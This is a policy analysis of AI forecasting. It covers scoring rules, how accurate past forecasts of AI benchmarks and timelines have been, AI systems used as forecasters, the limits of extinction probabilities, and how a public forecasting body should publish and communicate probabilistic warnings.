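The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect an average score of 0.21 by answering 30%, 0.25 by answering 50% and 0.30 by answering zero.

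Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 possible disasters a 2% chance and another gives each 6%. For every disaster that doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.0036, a difference that few officials would notice. If the disasters are independent, the chance that none happens is 36% when each has a true chance of 2%, and 4.5% when each has a true chance of 6%. A record with no disasters therefore favours the 2% forecast by eight to one. With one disaster, the advantage falls below three to one, and with two, the evidence slightly favours the 6% forecast.

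Questions about real AI hazards would be even less informative, because their outcomes aren't independent. A single breakthrough could make many kinds of attack easier at once, so 50 questions might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Scoring forecasters on events that happen more often, as Abaluck suggests, is a partial remedy. In biology, they could predict how well the next model will do on a virology test, or whether it will help someone past a known bottleneck in laboratory work. For automated AI research, they could predict how much a new model will speed up the training of older ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it about four times faster. A forecasting body could ask forecasters to predict the next model's speedup before its release, then check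 their predictions within months.

But a model passing a test is only the first step towards a disaster. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model passes the biology test, a 5% chance that a capable group then tries to cause a disaster with it, and a 10% chance that the group succeeds. The overall risk is 0.3%. If the group's chance of success is really 50%, the risk is 1.5%, but even perfect forecasts of test scores wouldn't show that the 10% estimate was wrong.

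The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament illustrates this limit. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Yet their estimates of the long-run risks from AI had remained far apart after months of structured argument. An official can't use these accuracy scores to decide which group's estimate of disaster to believe.

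### Intelligence reports and a classified market

Intelligence agencies have traditionally put their forecasts in words instead of numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared such forecasts with the prices in a classified prediction market, where American intelligence staff traded points instead of money. They drew 99 questions from 41 high-quality reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. Five other experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the text implied.

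On average, the market missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports missed it by 42. The market had more recent news, but this explained little of its lead. When the readers took later events into account, the reports' average error only fell to 39 points. Neither source was well calibrated. Of 15 events with a market probability of around 70%, only four happened.

The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readings, their estimates differed by 50 points or more. After reading one of those reports, one official might have thought an event likely and another might have thought it unlikely.

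This vagueness also makes the result hard to interpret, because the forecasts readers gave before opening the reports correlated fairly strongly with the numbers they later attributed to the text. By Brier score, the readers' own forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's. The study is therefore better evidence for asking analysts to give numerical forecasts than for replacing them with a market.

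The reports were still useful as explanations. In 37 cases a reader moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the report's, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that some readers learned more from the analysis than from its conclusion. A public body that published only probabilities would not give readers that benefit.

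### AI systems as forecasters

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports. FutureSearch, one of several startups that sell AI forecasts, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. AI forecasting systems typically break a question into smaller ones, search for evidence, collect forecasts from several language models and combine them. They can also read sources that most human forecasters would skip. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It also reports that such systems can be overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

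ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from data series such as economic statistics and half from prediction platforms. In October 2025 the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

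"Statistically indistinguishable" leaves room for a real difference that the data are too noisy to confirm. The superforecasters also answered different questions, in 2024, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a comparison with past human forecasts isn't a race. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in this argument, but the institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

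Another difficulty with the platform questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well just by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than this price by 11 August, and that none had beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Many questions about AI hazards have no liquid market, and the platform questions can't show how well Cassi's system or the superforecasters would do without one.

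Metaculus has compared people and AI systems on the same new questions. Its professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), although chance could explain one of those leads. The professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. Metaculus (2026) projected in February 2026 that AI models would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

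Specialised systems may reach that point sooner. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. At that price, even a small public office could afford a competitive system. The result doesn't prove that AI systems have overtaken people, because the contest covers only four months and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best.

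A public forecasting body should test any AI forecasting system on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Developers often use questions that have already been resolved because they can score the forecasts immediately, but the answers may be in the model's training data or turn up in its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects several early claims of superhuman forecasting for this reason.

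### Using AI to forecast AI

Governments have begun to try these systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting startup Mantic has worked for the British government. A body that forecasts AI has particular reasons to want these systems, because it could use them to update hundreds of forecasts whenever a developer released a model.

But skill at forecasting elections and oil prices may not carry over to AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in the field. One possible reason is that they usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which can fail when the technology changes fast. Telling an AI system to assume rapid progress doesn't solve this because, according to the institute's experts, the system then raises all its estimates about AI without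 working out what would follow from that progress. The institute also found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, the kind a ministry would ask when choosing between policies. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

Some techniques that help bots win tournaments would also make a public body's forecasts worse. In a survey after an autumn 2025 contest, 38% of prize winners reported setting a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, and winners who did so tended to score higher. These limits cap the penalty when a confident forecast turns out wrong. But a bot with a 1% minimum would give the same probability to a catastrophe with a 1-in-100 chance and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance.

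Agreement among AI forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them run on models from the same few companies. Averaging five equally good forecasters reduces the expected squared error by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The forecasts are also about those same companies. An OpenAI model might have to estimate whether OpenAI's next product is dangerous, and its training could bias its answer without anyone at the company intending it.

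A public body could sensibly use AI systems now to forecast test scores, release dates and minor incidents, where it would soon have hundreds of results to score them against. For disasters, it would do better to use them to gather evidence and criticise human forecasts. It should publish human and AI forecasts separately until the AI systems have a good record on questions about AI.

The body should also publish in advance which kinds of question it trusts its AI systems to answer. The blogger Scott Alexander, of Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow AI under a treaty enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside the systems' competence. He may be right, but without a list published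 beforehand, an official could dismiss any unwelcome forecast in the same way.

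## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledged that political experts had predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did, and that AI might be even harder to predict. But the researchers surveyed expected AI to reach many milestones within a decade, so their forecasts could eventually be checked. Nearly ten years later, there are enough results to judge forecasts of test scores, a few to judge forecasts of AI's effects on the world, and almost none to judge forecasts of general AI or catastrophe.

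### Test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, uses problems from mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On the multiple-choice test MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Systems also improved somewhat faster than forecast at understanding videos, but somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

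The MATH result came out on the last day that counted. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They would still have been wrong to treat a jump to 50% as nearly impossible. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026.

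Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the June 2023 results fell well within his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the crowd on Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, while Hypermind's forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU. One participant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A forecasting body with access to unreleased models would often know such results early too.

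The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
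| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' figures implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four of these results would happen, because that was the chance they gave the least likely one. If the results had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000, but a better language model does better on all the tests.

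The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, so a forecasting body couldn't correct its forecasts by predicting faster progress on everything. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

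More recent forecasts of test scores have often been too low as well. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

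Some of that could have been luck. According to a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one model gets a lucky score rises when several companies enter models. But Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. That would be eight of the 15 problems, which luck can't plausibly explain.

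In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. If horizons double every four months, a model would pass the experts' figure about two weeks later. The median could still be right if progress almost stopped, or if METR couldn't measure later models reliably.

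Another group did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
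| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

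The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24%. Even so, it was more accurate than many experts' later forecasts. In August 2025 Todd, a member of the institute's panel who was more optimistic than most of it, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more inclined than most experts to expect fast progress, which happened to be right in 2025. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than the rest, so a new body shouldn't choose its forecasters by how soon they expect general AI.

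Todd blames his own low forecasts partly on assuming that scores rise by a fixed amount in each period. If a score that rose from 2% to 4% in six months keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 8%, then 16%, then 32%. A forecaster who adds two points each time will expect only 6%, 8% and 10%. Doubling has to stop as scores approach the maximum, but the forecasts will be far too low long before then. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this mistake in late 2025. Other forecasters may have done the same, so it would be risky to assume that the next forecasts will also be too low.

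### Money, work and danger

Forecasters have greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. AI Digest's respondents underestimated it by almost half over a single year. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

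Forecasters haven't underestimated everything, though. AI Digest's respondents expected over three times as much public concern about technology as surveys found. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This forecast was correct but easy, since someone who assumed no change would also have got it right.

There is very little evidence on how accurate forecasts of dangerous AI abilities have been. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk grades it gives its own models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher grade for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three grades went up. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions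 are too few to judge accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April. A public body that used companies' own grades as its questions would face the same problem.

Test scores may also predict useful work less well than forecasters assumed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their staff's use of AI. On real work, the models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

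Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the estimates by ten still leaves them three to four times too long. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools, and staff may give harder tasks to a model once they trust it. His figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that a forecast can be right about test results and badly wrong about what the test is meant to measure.

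### AI 2027 and the date of general AI

*AI 2027* made many precise predictions about the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), its authors estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that speed, a change the scenario places 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they put the figure closer to 75%.

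The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gives a lower figure for 2025 than averaging over individual predictions (75%) or taking the median prediction (84%). They explain why they prefer the lower figure, but they were grading their own work, and a public body would do better to have someone else do it. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

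Overall, *AI 2027* predicted progress about a third to a half faster than what happened, which is a small error for such a dramatic story. But its most famous part, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people, was set in 2027, and a good record on 2025 can't show whether that will happen.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but surveys show how much they change. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for full automation of labour by 48 years. Asking the question differently can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

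Smaller groups change their minds quickly too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months for an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. One reason the group gives is faster growth in time horizons. Another is that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

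The Metaculus crowd's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question's rules require one system to pass several tests, including an old video game and a form of Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The date could therefore move later just because no company enters a model in these tests. This makes it hard to tell whether Metaculus and the AI Futures Project disagree about AI or are only answering different questions.

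The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a more demanding kind of general AI, which would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, assuming it does, was 2050. People often quote 2050 alone, but the two forecasts together imply only about a 40% chance by that year.

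Most known errors in forecast dates were dates that were too late. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. Such errors should appear first, because a forecast of 2054 can prove too late in any year before then but can't prove too early until 2054. By now, only forecasts of early dates could have proved too early. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

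### Can anyone give a probability of extinction?

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They started from the premise that a government that restricts what people may do because of a risk should be able to justify its estimate of that risk to people who don't already share its fears.

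There are three possible ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use the frequency of past events, as with asteroid impacts, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a well-tested theory of how the extinction would happen, but there isn't one. The third is to rely on the judgement of skilled forecasters. This works for elections because forecasters can show a track record, but nobody can build up a record on extinctions.

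In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A number like 3% looks as if it were calculated from past data, as insurance risks are, and an official body would give it more authority. Because the loss would be almost unlimited, even a tiny probability could seem to justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worth adopting across a wide range of estimates, such as better general defences.

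One reply is that government decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that doesn't buy a $10 billion safeguard meant to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is acting as though that chance is below 2% or the safeguard won't work. It would be better to state that assumption openly so that critics can challenge it.

This is right, but it doesn't make the estimate any more reliable. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying if the probability were above 0.2%, so people who put it at 3% and people who put it at 0.38% would both buy it. Neither group would buy it at $100 billion. Which group is right matters only if the safeguard costs between about $2 billion and $15 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore works well for cheap precautions but helps little with expensive ones, where an official would most want an estimate and has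 the least reason to trust it.

Supporters of forecasting also reply that short-range forecasts can be tested. This answers the claim that all AI forecasting is guesswork, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize forecasts of extinction. In the tournament, the people who did best on the short-range questions were as worried about long-run risks as the rest.

More results are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one. Either way, the result will be better evidence of who understands the speed of AI progress than of who is right about the risk of extinction. On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody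 has shown they can estimate that risk.

### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues take a middle position, advising planners to use forecasts of general AI to structure scenarios without relying on an exact probability or date. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. These planners ask whether a war is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether anyone is ready for it.

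An AI planner could do the same with a scenario in which AI automates most AI research by 2028. The planner would work out what each agency would need and choose the signs that should prompt a review. One sign Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Forecast dates can shift by years, but a plan made for 2028 remains useful if the event comes in 2031.

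A ministry with ten plausible scenarios and money to prepare for two has to choose partly by how likely it thinks each one is. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power and investment are good enough to guide near-term action, and they want more forecasts of what would happen under different policies. They argue that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular decision would change that.

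### What a new body could promise

The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. A forecast based on that range quickly loses precision. The faster rate gives a result about 1.6 times the slower one after six months, six times after two years, and more than 7,000 times after ten years. These gaps assume that progress stays between the two rates, which it may not.

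A body could reasonably promise calibrated ranges for test scores, model releases and similar questions six months ahead. If it published 80% ranges for 50 independent questions, about 40 results should fall inside them. Fewer than 35 would suggest that the ranges were too narrow, and more than 45 that they were too wide. The failures of 2021 and 2022 came from forecasters who could see only public models. Companies already have many of the models they will release in the next six months, so a body with access would partly be reporting what it had seen, and one without access should promise less.

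Forecasts two years ahead would need wide ranges. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9 over one year, and the same mistake two years running would make a forecast wrong by a factor of 3.6. The body could promise to publish a simple trend line beside each forecast and report which was more accurate. Beating the trend would be hard, since even the tournament's combined forecasts didn't. For effects on jobs, crime or security, the body should say that it can't promise any particular accuracy because the track record is too limited.

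A public forecasting body couldn't credibly promise accurate forecasts ten years ahead. A forecast published in 2027 would have no score until 2037, and estimates in surveys of researchers have shifted by more than a decade in a single year. The body could still offer scenarios with rough probabilities, name the developments that would change them, and keep every old version public so that readers could see how often its forecasts had changed. It couldn't promise a measured level of accuracy for the probability of extinction, over either six months or ten years.

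## What the body would publish

A body that can forecast test scores six months ahead but can't promise any particular accuracy about catastrophes should present the two differently. Its readers also need different information. A hospital's head of IT wants to know whether to shut down a system this week, while a finance ministry wants to know what to budget for in 2030. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that weather forecast formats that suit the scientists who develop them may confuse less specialised users, so forecasters have to know how people use the information. Seven products would cover the main users of AI forecasts.

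| Product | Main users | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bulletin | Regulators, security teams, insurers, journalists | Every three months | What AI can do now, and forecasts for the next six to 12 months |
| Long-range outlook | Budget and defence planners | Yearly | Scenarios for the next ten years, with rough probabilities |
| Conditional forecast | Legislators and ministers with a decision pending | On request, at least a month before the decision | The probability of stated outcomes under each option |
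| Alert level | Hospitals, banks, power and water companies | Monthly review | One of four grades for each hazard |
| Urgent warning | People who may have to act within days | Within 24 hours of the evidence | The systems at risk, the probability of harm and an expiry date |
| Confidential briefing | Security-cleared officials, and operators at risk | Monthly, and before major model releases | The secret evidence behind the public numbers |
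| Error report | Anyone deciding whether to trust the body | Yearly | Every forecast that came due, with its score, plus false alarms and missed events |

### How often to publish

Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, where analysts follow many indicators in real time and look for sudden breaks as well as trends. If time horizons double every four months, a figure in a yearly bulletin will be too low by a factor of eight when the next bulletin comes out. With a quarterly bulletin the factor is 1.7, and with a monthly one it is 1.2.

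METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a monthly bulletin would mostly report measurement noise. Publishing every three months seems a reasonable compromise, with a special issue whenever a new result falls outside the last published range. The body could update its raw data on a public website every day.

A small staff could keep to this schedule. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their report, while researchers directed the work and checked the facts. A forecasting body could do the same for routine text, but people should still write the forecasts and the dissents.

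The long-range outlook can come out once a year, because budgets are annual and ten-year forecasts are too uncertain to benefit from frequent small revisions. An essay for CEPA, a think tank, suggests borrowing the format of climate reports, which describe a world that is one, two or three degrees warmer. An AI outlook could describe a world in which AI has displaced 5%, 10% or 20% of jobs, or can work alone for a week, a month or a year. The essay's author, who works at Google DeepMind, also thinks society has time to prepare for such changes, but planners who doubt that can still use the format because it doesn't depend on when each world arrives. The outlook would need to combine several measures, though, since AI that can work alone for a month might displace many workers or few.

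Some proposals for a long-range report extend to strategy. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes an authoritative "AGI Preparedness Report", led by someone with exceptional political authority, that would outline a European strategy. A forecasting body should leave strategy to others.

Conditional forecasts have to be timed to the decisions they are meant to inform. A forecast published the week after a vote is too late to inform it, and one published a year before may describe models that nobody uses any more.

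The body should have a firm rule that its confidential briefings may add evidence but must give the same probability as the public bulletin. Otherwise officials and the public will prepare for different dangers, and a leaked briefing will discredit the bulletin. If publishing the probability would reveal a secret, the body should withhold it and announce that it has done so.

The error report would be yearly for a different reason, which is that one quarter has too few forecasts to show whether the body's ranges are too narrow. Suppose 15 forecasts come due each quarter, and the body's 80% ranges contain only 65% of the results on average. In one quarter, about ten results would fall inside the ranges instead of 12, which could easily be chance. Over a year, about 39 would fall inside instead of 48, which is unlikely to be chance.

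### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose a bank can spend $20 million to protect itself against an AI-driven attack that would cost it $1 billion. If *p* is the probability of the attack, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avoid, then doing nothing costs *pL* on average and acting costs *C*. The bank should therefore act when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, which here is 20 divided by 1,000, or 2%.

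*L* is only the loss that the precaution prevents. If the $20 million would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to 4%. The rule also assumes the bank must decide now. If it could wait a month for better evidence at little risk, waiting might be better even at 3%.

A small hospital that would have to spend $3 million to avoid a loss of $10 million has a threshold of 30%. If the body forecasts a 6% chance of an attack, the bank should act, because it would spend $20 million to avoid an average loss of $60 million. The hospital shouldn't, because it would spend $3 million to avoid an average loss of $600,000.

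No single alert threshold suits both. If the body raises an alert only at 10%, the bank gets no alert at 6% and is $40 million worse off on average. If it raises the alert at 2%, the hospital wastes $2.4 million by responding. The body can't set a separate alert for every organisation, and it doesn't know most of their costs. But if it prints the 6% beside the alert, each organisation can compare that with its own threshold.

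### Probability in words and numbers

Many official reports give probabilities in words. Verma, Howgego and Padma set out the definitions used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC: "very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. The bank couldn't use these words even if it knew the definitions, because its threshold is 2% and "very unlikely" covers both 1% and 9%.

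Most readers don't know how the IPCC defines its probability terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range in each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

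In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions, rising to 40% when the numbers were in the text. Most readers still misunderstood, partly because the IPCC defines the extreme terms more narrowly than people ordinarily use them. Budescu recommends changing the definitions to match what people already mean, always printing the range, and letting authors narrow it when they have good evidence.

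Numbers also make the way people interpret probability words more consistent across languages. That matters for a body with both American and Chinese readers, since Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms differ from the official definitions even more than British readers' do.

In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people and found that participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability". A bulletin about a rare disaster should therefore use wording such as "there is a small probability of a disaster, about 2%", because readers may take "unlikely" as a sign that the experts are divided.

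Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with 5,780 people in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

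Average trust in the number was 4.5 on a seven-point scale when no uncertainty was given, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations across the four online experiments, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the headline rate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much.

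These experiments concerned facts about the present, so they apply best to the body's estimates of what AI can already do. Participants also never saw a forecast turn out wrong, as can happen to the body's forecasts in public. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers didn't perceive the number as any more or less uncertain. Few readers of an AI bulletin will know whether 5 to 40 hours is a wide range for a time horizon, so the bulletin should tell them, perhaps by printing the previous range beside it.

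### Better decisions on icy roads

People may understand a probability and still not use it well. LeClerc (2014) tested this in a dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, with a computer game based on the road-salting task from Joslyn and LeClerc (2012). Each student managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 winter days. Salting cost $1,000 a day. If the student didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid $6,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

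All 304 students saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Others got a recommendation on whether to salt, which a computer had correctly calculated from the 17% threshold. Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw only the temperature lost an average of $330 a day compared with perfect play. Those who saw a percentage lost $223, and those who saw days out of 100 lost $205. The recommendation didn't help significantly, and students who got it trusted the forecasts less than students who saw days out of 100.

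The probabilities did not significantly help students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. These students also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than did students who saw those same forecasts at the start. A new forecasting body should therefore begin with questions it can answer well, such as how AI models will score on tests next quarter, and take on harder ones once it has a track record.

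Showing probabilities also made some decisions worse. When the chance of freezing was just above the threshold, students who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance probably seemed too small to spend money on. People may be even less willing to take precautions against a 2% chance of catastrophe.

In a later experiment, LeClerc gave students both the probability and the recommendation. They made better decisions overall than students given only a temperature, but skipped salting about as often on nights just above the threshold. Printing a probability beside an alert seems to be better than printing either alone, though people will still tend to gamble on small risks.

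### False alarms and later compliance

One reason students ignored the recommendation is that it usually seemed wrong. In the first experiment, on days with the more accurate forecasts, about 60% of the recommendations to salt came before nights when it didn't freeze. On average, students followed the advice for only three days before abandoning it.

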